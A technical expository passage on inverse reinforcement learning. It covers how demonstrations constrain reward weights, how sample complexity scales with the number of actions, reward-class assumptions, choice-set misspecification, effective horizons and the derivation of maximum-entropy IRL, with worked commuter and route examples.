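Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this form from Ng and Russell's inequalities. Each inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane through the origin. With A possible actions, one demonstrated action gives A − 1 half-spaces, and N state-action pairs give up to N(A − 1). The weights that fit all the demonstrations lie where these half-spaces overlap, and this region is a cone.

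Many of the half-spaces are redundant. In the plaza with 100 streets, the two neighbours of the chosen street set the limits of the 3.6-degree range, and the other 97 inequalities follow from those two. In general, only alternatives that would be best under slightly different weights have any effect. Brown and Niekum give an example with six cells, white or grey, and four possible moves in each. The constraints from the entire optimal policy amount to saying that both colours are costly and that grey is costly enough to justify a detour. One demonstration that starts in the top right corner, where the detour begins, supplies all of this. Another optimal demonstration, from a different cell, leaves open the possibility that the two colours are equally bad, even though its moves also had three alternatives each. (This is why some methods choose demonstrations by the constraints they impose.)

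Comparing whole trips makes the number of alternatives look much larger. Four options at each of 15 junctions give about a billion possible routes, but only 45 ways to take one wrong turn and then carry on as usual. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that alternatives with several deviations often add only redundant constraints. In their main example, a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. The resulting half-spaces contain only weights that penalize mud at least as much as two steps. Seeing the robot walk through mud when a longer detour was available would put an upper limit on the penalty. Lee and colleagues represent the possible weights as points on a sphere and measure how informative a demonstration is by how much of the sphere's surface its constraints leave.

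An extra option can also make a choice less informative. Suppose a new road is faster, cheaper and prettier than all the others. A commuter who likes speed, savings and scenery will take it however they weigh the three, so the half-spaces from that choice rule out none of the weights the observer considered possible.

Under a linear reward, the size of the action set can matter very little, and this is clearest when the learner must predict each choice before seeing it. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, illustrate this setting with a medical resident who watches an attending physician. Each patient comes with a menu of interventions described by d attributes, such as benefit, side effects and cost. The physician picks the one with the highest weighted sum, using weights the resident never sees. Before seeing each choice, the resident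 recommends an intervention. The loss is the difference in value, by the physician's weights, between the physician's choice and the recommendation. Gupta and colleagues scale the weight and attribute vectors to length at most 1, so the loss on a single recommendation is at most 2. Their algorithm keeps the total loss below 13√d, or about 41 with ten attributes, regardless of the number of patients or the length of the menus.

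The number of possible actions does not affect the bound on total loss because the algorithm uses only one half-space per patient, the one that compares the physician's choice with the recommendation. If the two differ, the algorithm shifts its estimate of the weights in the direction of the difference; if they agree, there is no loss and the estimate stays the same. An older method by Gollapudi and colleagues, which *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) describes, shows why the total loss stays small. It keeps the region of weights that satisfy all the half-spaces so far and bases its recommendation on the region's centre. Over T patients, every mistake with a loss above 1/T removes a constant fraction of a slightly enlarged version of the region. Such mistakes become impossible by the time the region has shrunk by a factor of about T^d, so the total loss grows only as d log T.

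*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) gave the first method to achieve regret of order √d. The method is randomised and has no known efficient implementation. No learner can achieve a lower order. The proof uses d patients with two interventions each, where the i-th pair differs only in attribute i. The physician's preferences on the attributes are independent coin tosses, so earlier patients provide no evidence about later ones. The worst case therefore needs only two actions per patient, and longer menus can worsen it by at most a constant factor.

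These results bound the loss, not the error in the weights. If no two interventions ever differ in cost, the resident never learns how the physician weighs cost, but this causes no loss until a menu offers interventions whose costs differ enough to affect the choice. The learner must also know every relevant attribute. Sakaue assumes that every observed choice is exactly optimal. Gupta and colleagues assume only that it is at least as good as the recommendation, a milder condition that still excludes the lapses of a soft-optimal demonstrator.

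### When each action has its own value

The other extreme is a reward in which the value of one action is no evidence about the value of another. Belomestny and colleagues proved a lower bound for this case, with a soft-optimal demonstrator. States are points in an m-dimensional cube. The values of each action vary smoothly from state to state, and α measures how smoothly, but within a state the values of different actions need have no connection. With N state-action pairs, every estimator has, on some problem, an expected squared error in the reward of at least

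c · (β²A/N)^(2α/(2α+m))

where c does not depend on β, A or N. (Their own symbols are λ for the temperature, β for the smoothness and d for the dimension.) A and N appear only as the ratio A/N, so to keep the error fixed N must grow in proportion to A. Ten times as many actions require ten times as many observed choices.

With only one state, the exponent becomes 1 and this is easy to check by hand. Suppose a commuter chooses among ten routes about equally often. In 1,000 mornings, each route comes up about 100 times. The observer knows each route's frequency to within about 10%, and its value to within about 0.1β, because values are β times the logarithm of frequencies. With 100 routes, each comes up about ten times, and the error in its value is about 0.32β. The squared error rises from about 0.01β² to 0.1β², in line with β²A/N.

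The proof extends this to many states. Belomestny and colleagues divide the cube into small cells and the actions into pairs. In each cell, for each pair, they either leave the two values alone or raise one slightly and lower the other. This creates about A/2 separate yes-or-no questions per cell. The changes are too small to alter the demonstrator's behaviour much, so the demonstrator still takes each action about one time in A, and only about 2N/A of the observations are relevant to any given pair. These are also split among the cells, so an accurate estimate requires many observations when the state has many dimensions. With α = 1 and m = 4 the exponent is 1/3, so halving the squared error takes eight times as many observations.

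The bound does not account for reward ambiguity, because the learner may already know the arbitrary function f that the demonstrator's behaviour leaves open, as well as the transition probabilities. The theorem assumes that any state can follow any other, with a probability density between fixed limits, so the demonstrator visits the whole cube. It also requires N to exceed a threshold at least of order A, so it does not apply when there are far fewer observations than actions, although in that case an observer without further assumptions has not seen most of the actions even once.

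Belomestny and colleagues also give a nearly matching upper bound for their least-squares method, which uses neural networks for the policy. The bound has the same power of β²A/N, with extra logarithmic factors and a factor for the time it takes the demonstrator's position to become nearly independent of the starting point. It applies when the reward is computed with exact transition probabilities, and it assumes a limit on how far apart the best and worst actions in a state can be. Without that limit, some actions could be so rare that the observer would practically never see them.

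Both bounds weight the error in each reward by how often the demonstrator visits that state and takes that action. An action with probability p comes up about pN times, so the squared error in its estimated value is about β²/(pN). Multiplying by the weight p leaves β²/N, and summing over A actions gives β²A/N again. This weighting is lenient toward errors on rare actions. An action taken once in 10,000 choices has a squared error a hundred times that of an action taken once in 100, but the two add equally to the total. If a planner weights every action equally, including the ones people now avoid, the average squared error is at least β²A/N, and it is larger the more unevenly the demonstrator chooses.

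### A favourite among many mediocre options

A soft-optimal demonstrator with many options may rarely choose the best one. Suppose the best option's value is 5β higher than that of every other option. Its exponentiated value is then e⁵, or about 148, times that of any other option, so with A options the demonstrator picks it with probability of about 148/(148 + A − 1).

| Number of options | Lead of 5β over each rival: share of choices that go to the best option |
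|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |

No single rival is chosen often, but together the rivals are chosen more often than the best option. To be chosen 99.3% of the time against 999 rivals, the best option would need a lead of about 11.9β, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals. The problem arises wherever a model picks from a very long list, as a language model does when it picks its next token.

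An observer who sees one choice among the 1,000 options and assumes it is the best will be wrong 87% of the time. Seeing more choices helps, since the favourite comes up in 13% of them and any given rival in fewer than 0.1%. The favourite has a 75% chance of appearing at least twice in twenty choices. Measuring how far it leads a particular rival takes many more choices, since that rival comes up only about once in 1,150. If the observer already knew that all the rivals were equally good, they could work out the favourite's lead from its share alone.

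The last rows of the table are doubtful as a description of people. A shopper with a clear favourite probably doesn't pick something else 87% of the time just because the shop stocks 999 mediocre alternatives. The formula gives every item its own share of the probability, so its predictions depend on what the modeller counts as a separate option.

### Options that are nearly the same

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) begins with two equally good routes to a goal, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. A soft-optimal demonstrator takes the left route half the time. If the modeller adds two more routes on the right, almost identical to the one already there, the predicted share of the left route falls to a quarter, even though the left route itself hasn't changed.

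They tested this with 80 people recruited online, each of whom saw one version of the choice. With one route on each side, 47.5% of those who took either chose the left. With three similar routes on the right, the soft-optimal model predicts that 23% will go left, but 41% did. An observer who applied the model to the second result would conclude that people prefer the left route to each of the right ones by about 0.7β, even though the first result shows, if anything, a slight preference for the right. Only 37 participants saw the version with three routes on the right, so the 41% is rough, but it differs significantly from 23%.

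Their alternative model, LESS, divides the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by a measure of how many other trajectories have similar features. Trajectories with identical features then share the probability of a single option. LESS predicted 47.5% for the second version, which was not significantly different from the observed 41%. The model still depends on which features the modeller uses to judge similarity, and Bobu and colleagues name this as a limitation.

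Near-duplicates also affect how much an observer learns from a demonstration. If a person's trajectory resembles many others, the normaliser contains many high-reward alternatives, and the soft-optimal model gives the demonstration a low probability even under the right reward. The observer then learns too little from it, and too much from a trajectory with few neighbours. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that inference was more accurate when the observer used the same model that had generated the demonstrations, whether that was the soft-optimal model or LESS. The case for LESS therefore depends on people choosing as it predicts.

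Bobu and colleagues then had twelve people guide a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a coffee mug past a laptop, close to a table or away from their own bodies. There are far too many possible trajectories to compute the normaliser exactly, so the observer has to estimate it from a sample. They ran the inference with ten different samples and compared the results. With one demonstration and samples of up to 100 trajectories, LESS gave more consistent results than the soft-optimal model on the laptop task. With 300 or more trajectories, the difference disappeared. When they pooled all twelve demonstrations, the soft-optimal model was more consistent. Since nobody knew the participants' true rewards, the experiment could not show which model was more accurate.

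The number of actions, A, is therefore partly a modelling decision. A steering wheel has a continuous range of angles, which a modeller might divide into ten actions or a thousand. The bound of Belomestny and colleagues would require a hundred times as much data for the finer division, because it covers cases where the values of 30.0 and 30.1 degrees are unrelated. If the modeller assumes that neighbouring angles have similar values, the problem has added structure and the bound no longer applies.

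### Options the demonstrator did not have

So far the observer has known which actions were available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) considers what happens when the observer is wrong about this. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that believes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The robot has added a half-space constraint for a comparison that never took place, and this constraint excludes the shopper's real preferences.

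Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds with lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best route from one set, while the robot assumed that the person had chosen from another. The table shows the robot's average loss in true reward compared with a robot that knew the right set. Each average covers 24 cases.

| What the robot assumes | Best route open to the person | Average loss |
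|---|---|---|
| Too few routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many routes | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some wrongly added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many routes | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some wrongly added | No | 2.059 |

A negative loss means that the error helped. This can happen when the person's choice is also the best route in the robot's larger set, because all the extra half-space constraints are then true and the robot learns from comparisons the person never made. Assuming too few routes loses the same information, and in the simulations the two effects were exactly opposite. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average loss is zero whenever the person would choose the same route from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be the other way round.

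The large losses occur when the robot wrongly assumes that the person rejected a better route. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst route in the robot's assumed set. One simulated person could choose only between two long routes through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot's set contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long routes with more lava. A few cases like this account for most of the average loss of 2.059. The highest loss was 24.7, while the median in every row was zero.

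Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set, since this makes the case in the table's last row less likely. The advice is sound if the person knows the options well, but riskier if they overlook some, because the person may never have considered the options the robot adds. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also included one that avoided the lava by stopping elsewhere. That extra route led to a loss of 0.67. The peanut shopper is a similar case. Leaving out an option the person does consider is easier to catch, because the person reveals the mistake as soon as they choose that option.

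People who watch a robot also consider only some of the alternatives. Lee and colleagues chose a robot's demonstrations based on the alternatives a human viewer would probably have in mind, rather than on every possible single wrong turn. Viewers then predicted the robot's behaviour better on difficult tests but worse on easy ones.

Sometimes the mismatch comes from the equipment. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies people who control a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along only some of its axes at a time. A person who can use only one axis at a time has to move the arm 7 cm to reach a point 3 cm to the side and 4 cm up, although the arm could travel 5 cm in a straight line. If the learner assumes that the person could have taken the straight line, it will infer a preference for right angles. A reward that depends on the demonstrated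 actions then imposes the joystick's limits on a robot that does not have them.

The method of Li, Jain and colleagues gives rewards for states only. It trains a network to estimate how many steps each state in a demonstration is from the goal, and rewards the robot for getting closer. An earlier version of this idea gave low scores to all states outside the demonstrations, which discouraged the robot from looking for shortcuts. The newer method instead identifies states where the network's estimates are reliable and fills in the values between them along the robot's own attempts. In a pick-and-place task on a real robot arm, the learned policy took 12 seconds, compared with 100 for behavioural cloning.

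The method works only if the task has a goal and the person cares about reaching it quickly. A learner cannot infer from the recordings alone whether someone moved the arm slowly because of the joystick or to avoid spilling the coffee. It would also need the set of actions the person could have taken.

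## Restricting the rewards that are considered

If the value of one action is no evidence about the value of another, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the number of actions. Most IRL methods avoid this by assuming that the values of different actions are related. They search only a structured reward class, a family of rewards that can be described with a few numbers. These methods can need far fewer demonstrations, but they rely on an assumption about the person that often can't be tested using the demonstrations.

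### What each class assumes

| Class | Condition on the reward | A commuter it cannot describe |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where φ lists d known features and w their weights | One who cares about something missing from the list |
| Sparse | Linear, with most weights equal to zero | One with many small likes and dislikes |
| State-only | r(s, a) = r(s, b) for all actions a and b | One who dislikes sharp turns wherever they lead |
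| Time-homogeneous | The same reward at every step of the trip | One who likes a coffee stop, but only early on |
| Minimum margin | Every alternative either ties with the demonstrated action or is worse by at least a fixed amount | One who finds two roads almost equally good |

A linear reward also fixes the rate at which features trade off against each other. If the features are minutes and euros, a minute is worth the same amount of money on a long trip as on a short one. The modeller can relax this by adding features such as the square of the travel time, since the reward only has to be linear in the weights. The modeller must still write the features by hand or get them from a pretrained model or related tasks.

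If the reward depends on only a few features, the list of candidate features can be long without requiring many more demonstrations. For example, if only three of 100 features matter, there are 161,700 possible sets of three, so specifying the right one takes about 17 bits, and then only three weights are left to learn. Komanduru and Honorio's method favours such rewards because it minimises the sum of absolute values.

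A state-only reward has S entries instead of S × A, so a larger action set doesn't add any reward values to estimate. The restriction would also rule out two of the three rewards that fitted the driver, leaving only Reward 2, which gives the ring road and the high street the same value. The observer would then conclude that the driver likes the station car park, which would be wrong if the driver likes the ring road.

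A minimum margin excludes rewards with near-ties. For example, a margin of 0.1 excludes the reward of the person who valued a muffin at 1 and a cake at 0.99, because those values differ by only 0.01.

### Ten weights instead of a million

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out how many demonstrations a linear reward requires. They model the demonstrator as soft-optimal and assume that the learner knows the environment. States and actions may be continuous, in which case the normaliser is an integral over the actions. The learner picks the weights w that minimise

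J(w) − w·φ̄

Here φ̄ is the average of the feature totals over the n demonstrated trips, for example 31 minutes, €1.40 in tolls and six sharp turns. J(w) is the highest achievable expected total reward with weights w, including the soft model's bonus for randomness. Minimising the difference finds the weights under which the demonstrator's average total reward comes closest to J(w). When transitions are deterministic, this is equivalent to maximum likelihood. The function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

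The demonstrations enter this formula only through the d averages in φ̄, so a larger action set does not give the learner more to estimate. All the statistical error comes from the gap between φ̄ and the demonstrator's true averages. The effect of that gap on the weights depends on the curvature of J. A small gap barely moves the minimum if J is steeply curved, but can move it a long way if J is almost flat.

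The curvature condition is that, at the best weights, J curves upwards in every direction, with a second derivative of at least some κ > 0. It fails if a change in the weights has no effect on behaviour, for example because every route has the same toll, or because two features always rise and fall together. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it fails only in such cases, so the learner can drop the directions that have no effect and apply the result to the rest.

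The other ingredient is the effective dimension,

d⋆ = trace(ΣK⁻¹)

where Σ is the covariance of the feature totals across the demonstrator's trips. It weighs the noise in each direction against the curvature in that direction and adds up the results. For large n, the expected squared error of the weights, scaled by the curvature, is about d⋆/n. If transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class reproduces the demonstrator, which makes the problem well-specified, then d⋆ is exactly βd.

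To compare behaviour instead of weights, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each of the demonstrator's trips, one divides its probability under the demonstrator's policy by its probability under the learner's and takes the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms. In the well-specified deterministic case it comes to about

d⋆/(2βn) = d/(2n)

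The temperature cancels, and neither S nor A appears.

With ten features and 100 demonstrations, the divergence is about 0.05 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An observer would need to see about 60 of the demonstrator's trips to reach odds of 20 to 1 that they came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. The walker in the plaza has two features, the east–west and north–south components of a street's direction. After 100 choices, the divergence is about 0.01 nats, whether there are four streets, 1,000 or a continuous range of directions.

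Now suppose that there are 1,000 states and 1,000 actions, and that the learner gives each of the million state-action pairs its own free value. By the same formula, reaching a divergence of 0.05 nats takes about ten million demonstrations. The two figures illustrate how the requirement scales, but they are not guarantees, because d/(2n) is a large-sample approximation.

The guarantee for finite samples has the same rate plus a remainder that shrinks as 1/n², but it applies only above a minimum n. In the well-specified deterministic case, this minimum is of order

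d · (B²/v) · log(1/δ)

where B is the largest possible length of the vector of feature totals. The variance v is βκ, and it measures how much the demonstrator's choices vary in the direction where they vary least. A careful demonstrator makes v small. If a driver takes the worse of two roads one time in 100, and the roads differ by 1 in the only feature, B²/v is about 100. That is reasonable, since the learner has to see a few lapses first.

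With the constants in the proof and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee requires more than 10,000 demonstrations for ten features even in the most favourable case, so it does not apply to the example with 100. The constants are probably very loose, but the work is purely theoretical and includes no experiments that measure how loose they are. A second version of the theorem holds for every n, but its error bound is larger, especially when β is small.

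No other method can improve on this rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, even when the weights are known to lie in an arbitrarily small region, for large enough n every estimator has a squared error of at least a constant times βd/n, with probability at least one half, for some weights in the region. The proof places at least 8^d candidate weight vectors in the region, far enough apart that mistaking one for another gives an error at least this large. Identifying one candidate takes at least 3d bits, but the n demonstrations provide at most d/4 bits. So even a learner who already knows the weights roughly needs demonstrations in proportion to d.

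The rate looks faster than Abbeel and Ng's 1/ε² mainly because it is for a squared error. Halving the error in the weights themselves still takes four times as many demonstrations.

Random transitions can greatly increase the number of demonstrations needed. In the earlier example, two roads lead to a quiet street 51% and 50% of the time. If quiet streets are the only feature and the driver takes each road about equally often, almost all the variation in where the driver ends up is due to chance. The effective dimension is then about 10,000β instead of β, and reaching a divergence of 0.05 nats takes about 100,000 demonstrations instead of ten. Part of the increase comes from the method, which uses how often the driver reached a quiet street and not which road the driver chose.

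### When no weights fit

When the reward class is misspecified, meaning that no reward in it reproduces the demonstrator, the learner's divergence is at most that of the best reward in the class plus a term that still shrinks as 1/n. More demonstrations reduce only the second term. If the best ten-feature reward has a divergence of 0.3 nats, for example, the learner's divergence approaches 0.3 nats as the number of demonstrations grows. The effective dimension is no longer tied to βd, although it cannot exceed B²/κ.

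A linear class can fail in this way on ordinary behaviour. Suppose a diner chooses among five restaurants. One has a medium price and is a medium distance away. The other four match it except that one is cheaper, one is more expensive, one is nearer and one is farther. The diner always goes to the middle one. Any nonzero weight on price would make either the cheaper or the more expensive restaurant better than the middle one, and any nonzero weight on distance would do the same for the nearer or the farther. If the diner is always optimal, the only linear reward that fits is zero everywhere.

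Lazzati and colleagues express this geometrically, treating each action's features as a point, for environments whose transitions are also linear in the features. Only actions in the same state need to be compared, because an optimal demonstrator only has to prefer the chosen action to the others available there. If no hyperplane separates the demonstrated actions from the rejected ones at any step of the trip, the feasible reward set contains only the zero reward. An unrestricted reward never has this problem, since it can give the middle restaurant a high value of its own.

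A soft-optimal model of the same diner also ends up with zero weights. It predicts that the diner will visit each restaurant one time in five, and its divergence stays at log 5, or about 1.61 nats, however many dinners are observed. But a modeller can notice this poor fit and add the squared differences from the medium price and medium distance as features. The middle restaurant can then have the highest reward.

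Missing features do more harm when the remaining features still fit the behaviour well. Suppose that a euro of toll bothers a commuter as much as two minutes of driving, and that a scenic road makes up for five minutes. In this town, all the scenic roads charge a €2 toll and no other roads do. An observer who considers time and tolls but not scenery sees the commuter drive an extra minute to use a toll road. The weights that fit best treat every euro paid as equivalent to half a minute saved, so the commuter appears to enjoy paying. These weights reproduce the commuter's behaviour perfectly, and more demonstrations only make the wrong answer more precise. In a town where the toll roads are ugly, the same weights would wrongly predict that the commuter drives further to use them.

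### When the transitions are slightly wrong

The d/n result assumes that the learner knows the environment. In practice, the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, and restrictions on the reward can make the answer extremely sensitive to errors in those estimates.

Metelli and colleagues studied this for a demonstrator who always acts optimally. They measured the distance between two feasible sets by finding, for each reward in one set, the nearest reward in the other, and then taking the largest of these gaps. If the learner knows the policy and the reward is unrestricted, the distance is at most 2H times the largest error in any estimated transition distribution, so small errors in the transitions cause small errors in the set.

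With state-only rewards, a small error in the learner's estimates can cause a large error in the reward. Suppose a driver choosing between two roads always takes the one that leads to a quiet street 51% of the time, but the learner estimates 49%. The true reward, 1 for quiet streets and −1 for other streets, explains the driver's choice, but under the learner's estimate it makes the chosen road worse than the alternative by 0.02. An unrestricted learner can correct this by adding a bonus of 0.02 for taking that road, which keeps the reward very close to the true one. A state-only reward cannot include such a bonus. The nearest state-only reward that fits the learner's estimate gives both kinds of street a value of 0, which is 1 away from the true reward on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap stays the same if the estimate improves to 49.9%, and disappears only when the estimate reaches 50%.

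Metelli and colleagues give a similar example for time-homogeneous rewards, in which the sets stay at least a quarter of a point apart. For rewards with a minimum margin, they show that a small error can leave no feasible reward. In a numerical version of their example, a trip has 101 decisions. The driver's first road leads with probability 0.51 to a place where the reward is 1 at each of the remaining 100 steps, and otherwise to a place where it is −1 at each. The alternative leads to either place with equal probability. The rewards for the two roads themselves can put the driver's road ahead by at most 2, and the later steps add another 2, so a required margin of 4 is just attainable. If the learner estimates the probability as 0.50, the later steps add nothing, and no reward reaches the margin.

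An analyst who wants a restricted reward can reduce the risk of such jumps by checking whether the answer stays the same when the estimated transitions change slightly.

### Fitting the class to the data

A class with too few features leaves some divergence however much data there is, but adding features increases the number of demonstrations needed, possibly beyond what is available. By the d/(2n) approximation, each additional feature adds 1/(2n) nats of divergence from estimation error, which is 0.005 nats with 100 demonstrations. A feature is worth including if it lowers the divergence of the best reward in the class by more than that. The divergence of the best reward is unknown, so the learner needs a way to judge from the data when to stop adding features.

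Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, adapted a standard method from statistical learning. The modeller prepares several classes of rewards, preferably with each containing the one before. The learner finds the best reward in each class and scores the class by adding its misfit to the demonstrations and a penalty for its richness. The misfit is the size of the gradient of the total reward with respect to the policy's parameters, estimated from the demonstrated trajectories. This gradient should be zero if the policy is optimal for the reward, because no small adjustment of the policy could then increase the total. For linear rewards, the penalty is proportional to the summed size of the features divided by the square root of the number of trajectories. The learner picks the class with the lowest score.

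They tested the method on a simulated control problem in which the true cost is quadratic in both the state and the action. The five candidate classes were polynomials:

| Class | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1 | State and action |
| 2 | Class 1 and squares of the state |
| 3 (true) | Class 1 and squares of both |
| 4 | Class 3 and cubes of the state |
| 5 | Class 3 and cubes of both |

With 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps, the average misfit over 50 runs fell until class 3 and then hardly changed, while the penalty kept rising. The sum of the two was lowest for class 3, although a few runs selected class 1 or 2. Because the penalty shrinks as data accumulates, smaller data sets lead to simpler classes.

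The test favored the method because the true class was among the candidates. If none of the candidates includes scenery, the method cannot add it. In the town where only scenic roads have tolls, the misfit is already zero without scenery, so it would not show that anything is missing.

A learner can also limit complexity without changing the features, by assuming that the demonstrator plans less far ahead than they really do. With a discount factor of γ, the effective planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a shorter horizon often gives better results when demonstrations are scarce.

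Their explanation is that the horizon controls how many different policies the learner can end up with. When γ = 0, all rewards that agree on which action has the highest immediate reward in each state share one optimal policy, which is to always take that action. As γ grows, later rewards can outweigh immediate ones, so more policies become possible. Near γ = 1, the number of possible policies is at least S(A − 1)^(S−1) under mild conditions, which is more than 10⁴⁹ for 100 states and four actions. A learner that can choose among so many policies can easily overfit a small sample.

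If γ₀ is the true discount factor, R is the largest possible reward and M(γ) is the number of possible policies, their bound on the loss in value from N state-action pairs is

(2R/(1 − γ)²) · √( log(S·M(γ)/δ) / (2N) ) + R(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

The first term is the error from limited data, which grows with γ. The second is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which vanishes at γ = γ₀. The bound is too loose to be used for choosing a horizon. For γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90R, while even the worst policy loses at most 100R. The argument about policy counts also requires the best immediate action to be the same under all the rewards. If every state-action pair can have any reward, a learner can reproduce every deterministic policy with γ = 0.

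The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid world, with ten random environments of each kind and a true discount factor of 0.99. In two kinds, only a few goal cells carried a reward (four goals on a 10 × 10 grid and six on a 15 × 15 grid). In the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects, linearly in one and nonlinearly in the other. They ran Ng and Russell's linear programme with different discount factors and a maximum-entropy method with different planning horizons. They measured error by counting the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator.

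The best horizon was shorter than the true one for both algorithms, in all four tasks and with every amount of data. With little data, the errors first fell as the horizon grew and then rose sharply. The best horizon was long when there were very few demonstrations, because the learner had to plan to work out what to do in the many states it had not seen. It became shorter with somewhat more data, then gradually lengthened again as the amount of data increased further.

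A learner can benefit from this without knowing the true horizon. Xu and colleagues set aside 20% of the demonstrated pairs, fitted a reward to the rest for each of 20 randomly drawn discount factors, and kept the one that best predicted the pairs set aside. The resulting policies made almost as few errors as those chosen with access to the demonstrator's action in every state, and fewer than those learned with the true discount factor.

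With plenty of data, the linear programme made few errors even at very short horizons. It could then match the demonstrator state by state, much as behavioural cloning does. The maximum-entropy method could not do this because its rewards were linear in a limited set of features.

All of this concerns how well the learner imitates the demonstrator, but a shortened horizon also distorts what the learner infers about the demonstrator's preferences. If a commuter heads for an office 50 junctions away and the learner assumes a horizon of ten, the office is worth almost nothing at the start of the trip. The learner then has to account for the early turns by assigning reward to the roads themselves, and that reward will still favor those roads after the commuter changes jobs.

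## Maximum-entropy models of the demonstrator

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator is soft-optimal. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the same model from a rule for choosing among probability distributions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a later method based on theirs the most popular form of IRL.

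Ziebart and colleagues started from a gap in Abbeel and Ng's method of matching feature averages, which is that many different habits have the same averages. Suppose a commuter has three routes, which take 20, 25 and 30 minutes, and time is the only feature. The commuter's average is 23 minutes. All three rows of this table fit:

| | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
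| Habit 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Habit 2 | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Habit 3 | 55.4% | 29.2% | 15.4% | 0.97 |

Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero if the commuter always takes the same route and log 3, or about 1.10, if all three are equally likely. Habit 1 excludes the longest route and habit 2 the middle one, but the average gives no reason to exclude either. Ziebart and colleagues choose habit 3, the distribution with the greatest entropy, because any other would imply preferences that the averages do not support. Gleave and Toyer mention a second justification. If an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that fit the data, predicting with the maximum-entropy one keeps the expected error, measured by log probability, as low as possible.

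### From entropy to exponentiated reward

Let φ(τ) be the feature totals of a trajectory τ and φ̄ their average over the demonstrations. For now, every action has a certain outcome. The task is to maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) subject to Σ p(τ)φ(τ) = φ̄ and Σ p(τ) = 1. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, w to the feature averages and μ to the sum of the probabilities, and set the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero:

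−log p(τ) − 1 + w·φ(τ) + μ = 0

Solving for p(τ) gives

p(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ_τ′ exp(w·φ(τ′))

This is the soft-optimal model with β = 1, applied to whole trips, and Z is its normaliser. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraint. The reward is therefore linear in the features, as the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out.

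It remains to find w. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrated trips is w·φ̄ − log Z(w), and the derivative of log Z(w) is the model's own expected feature totals. The gradient is therefore

φ̄ − E_w[φ(τ)],

the demonstrated feature totals minus the expected ones. When it reaches zero, the averages match and the original constraint holds.

In the example, the weight starts at zero per minute, so all three routes are equally likely. The expected time is 25 minutes, and the gradient is 23 − 25 = −2. With a step size of 0.05, the weight becomes −0.1. The three probabilities change to 51%, 31% and 19%, and the expected time falls to 23.4 minutes. The next gradient is only −0.4, and further steps bring the weight to −0.128, which gives habit 3.

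The learner uses only the average from the demonstrations. If the commuter had habit 2 and never took the middle route, the fitted model would still give that route a probability of 29%. The modeller could see this misfit in the recorded trips, but would have to add a feature to correct it.

### Whole routes and single turns

Applying the exponential formula to ordinary Q-values at each junction gives different predictions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which begin on the same road. The Q-value of a turn reflects only the best continuation after it, so the two possible first turns have equal Q-values. The separate route therefore gets a probability of 50%, and the other two get 25% each. On the way back, the routes branch in different places, so the probabilities change. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in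 both directions.

The soft Q-values produce the same result one junction at a time. The shared road has two good continuations, which add a bonus of log 2 to its value, so the driver takes it twice as often as the separate road. Near-duplicate routes also get this bonus, which is a drawback because it takes probability away from the alternatives, as in the experiment with routes around an obstacle.

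### When outcomes are random

For random transitions, the 2008 paper multiplied exp(w·φ(τ)) by the probability of the transitions along the trajectory. This approximation assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour. It can be badly wrong when chance matters, as Gleave and Toyer show with an example of a risky shortcut.

For example, say a safe road has a total reward of 0, and a shortcut has a reward of 1 half the time and −100 the other half. The safe trip has weight e⁰ = 1. The shortcut has weight ½e¹, or about 1.36, when it goes well and practically none when it goes badly. The formula therefore predicts that the driver takes the shortcut 58% of the time, despite its expected reward of −49.5, and almost always gets the reward of 1. No driver could achieve this, since the shortcut goes wrong half the time.

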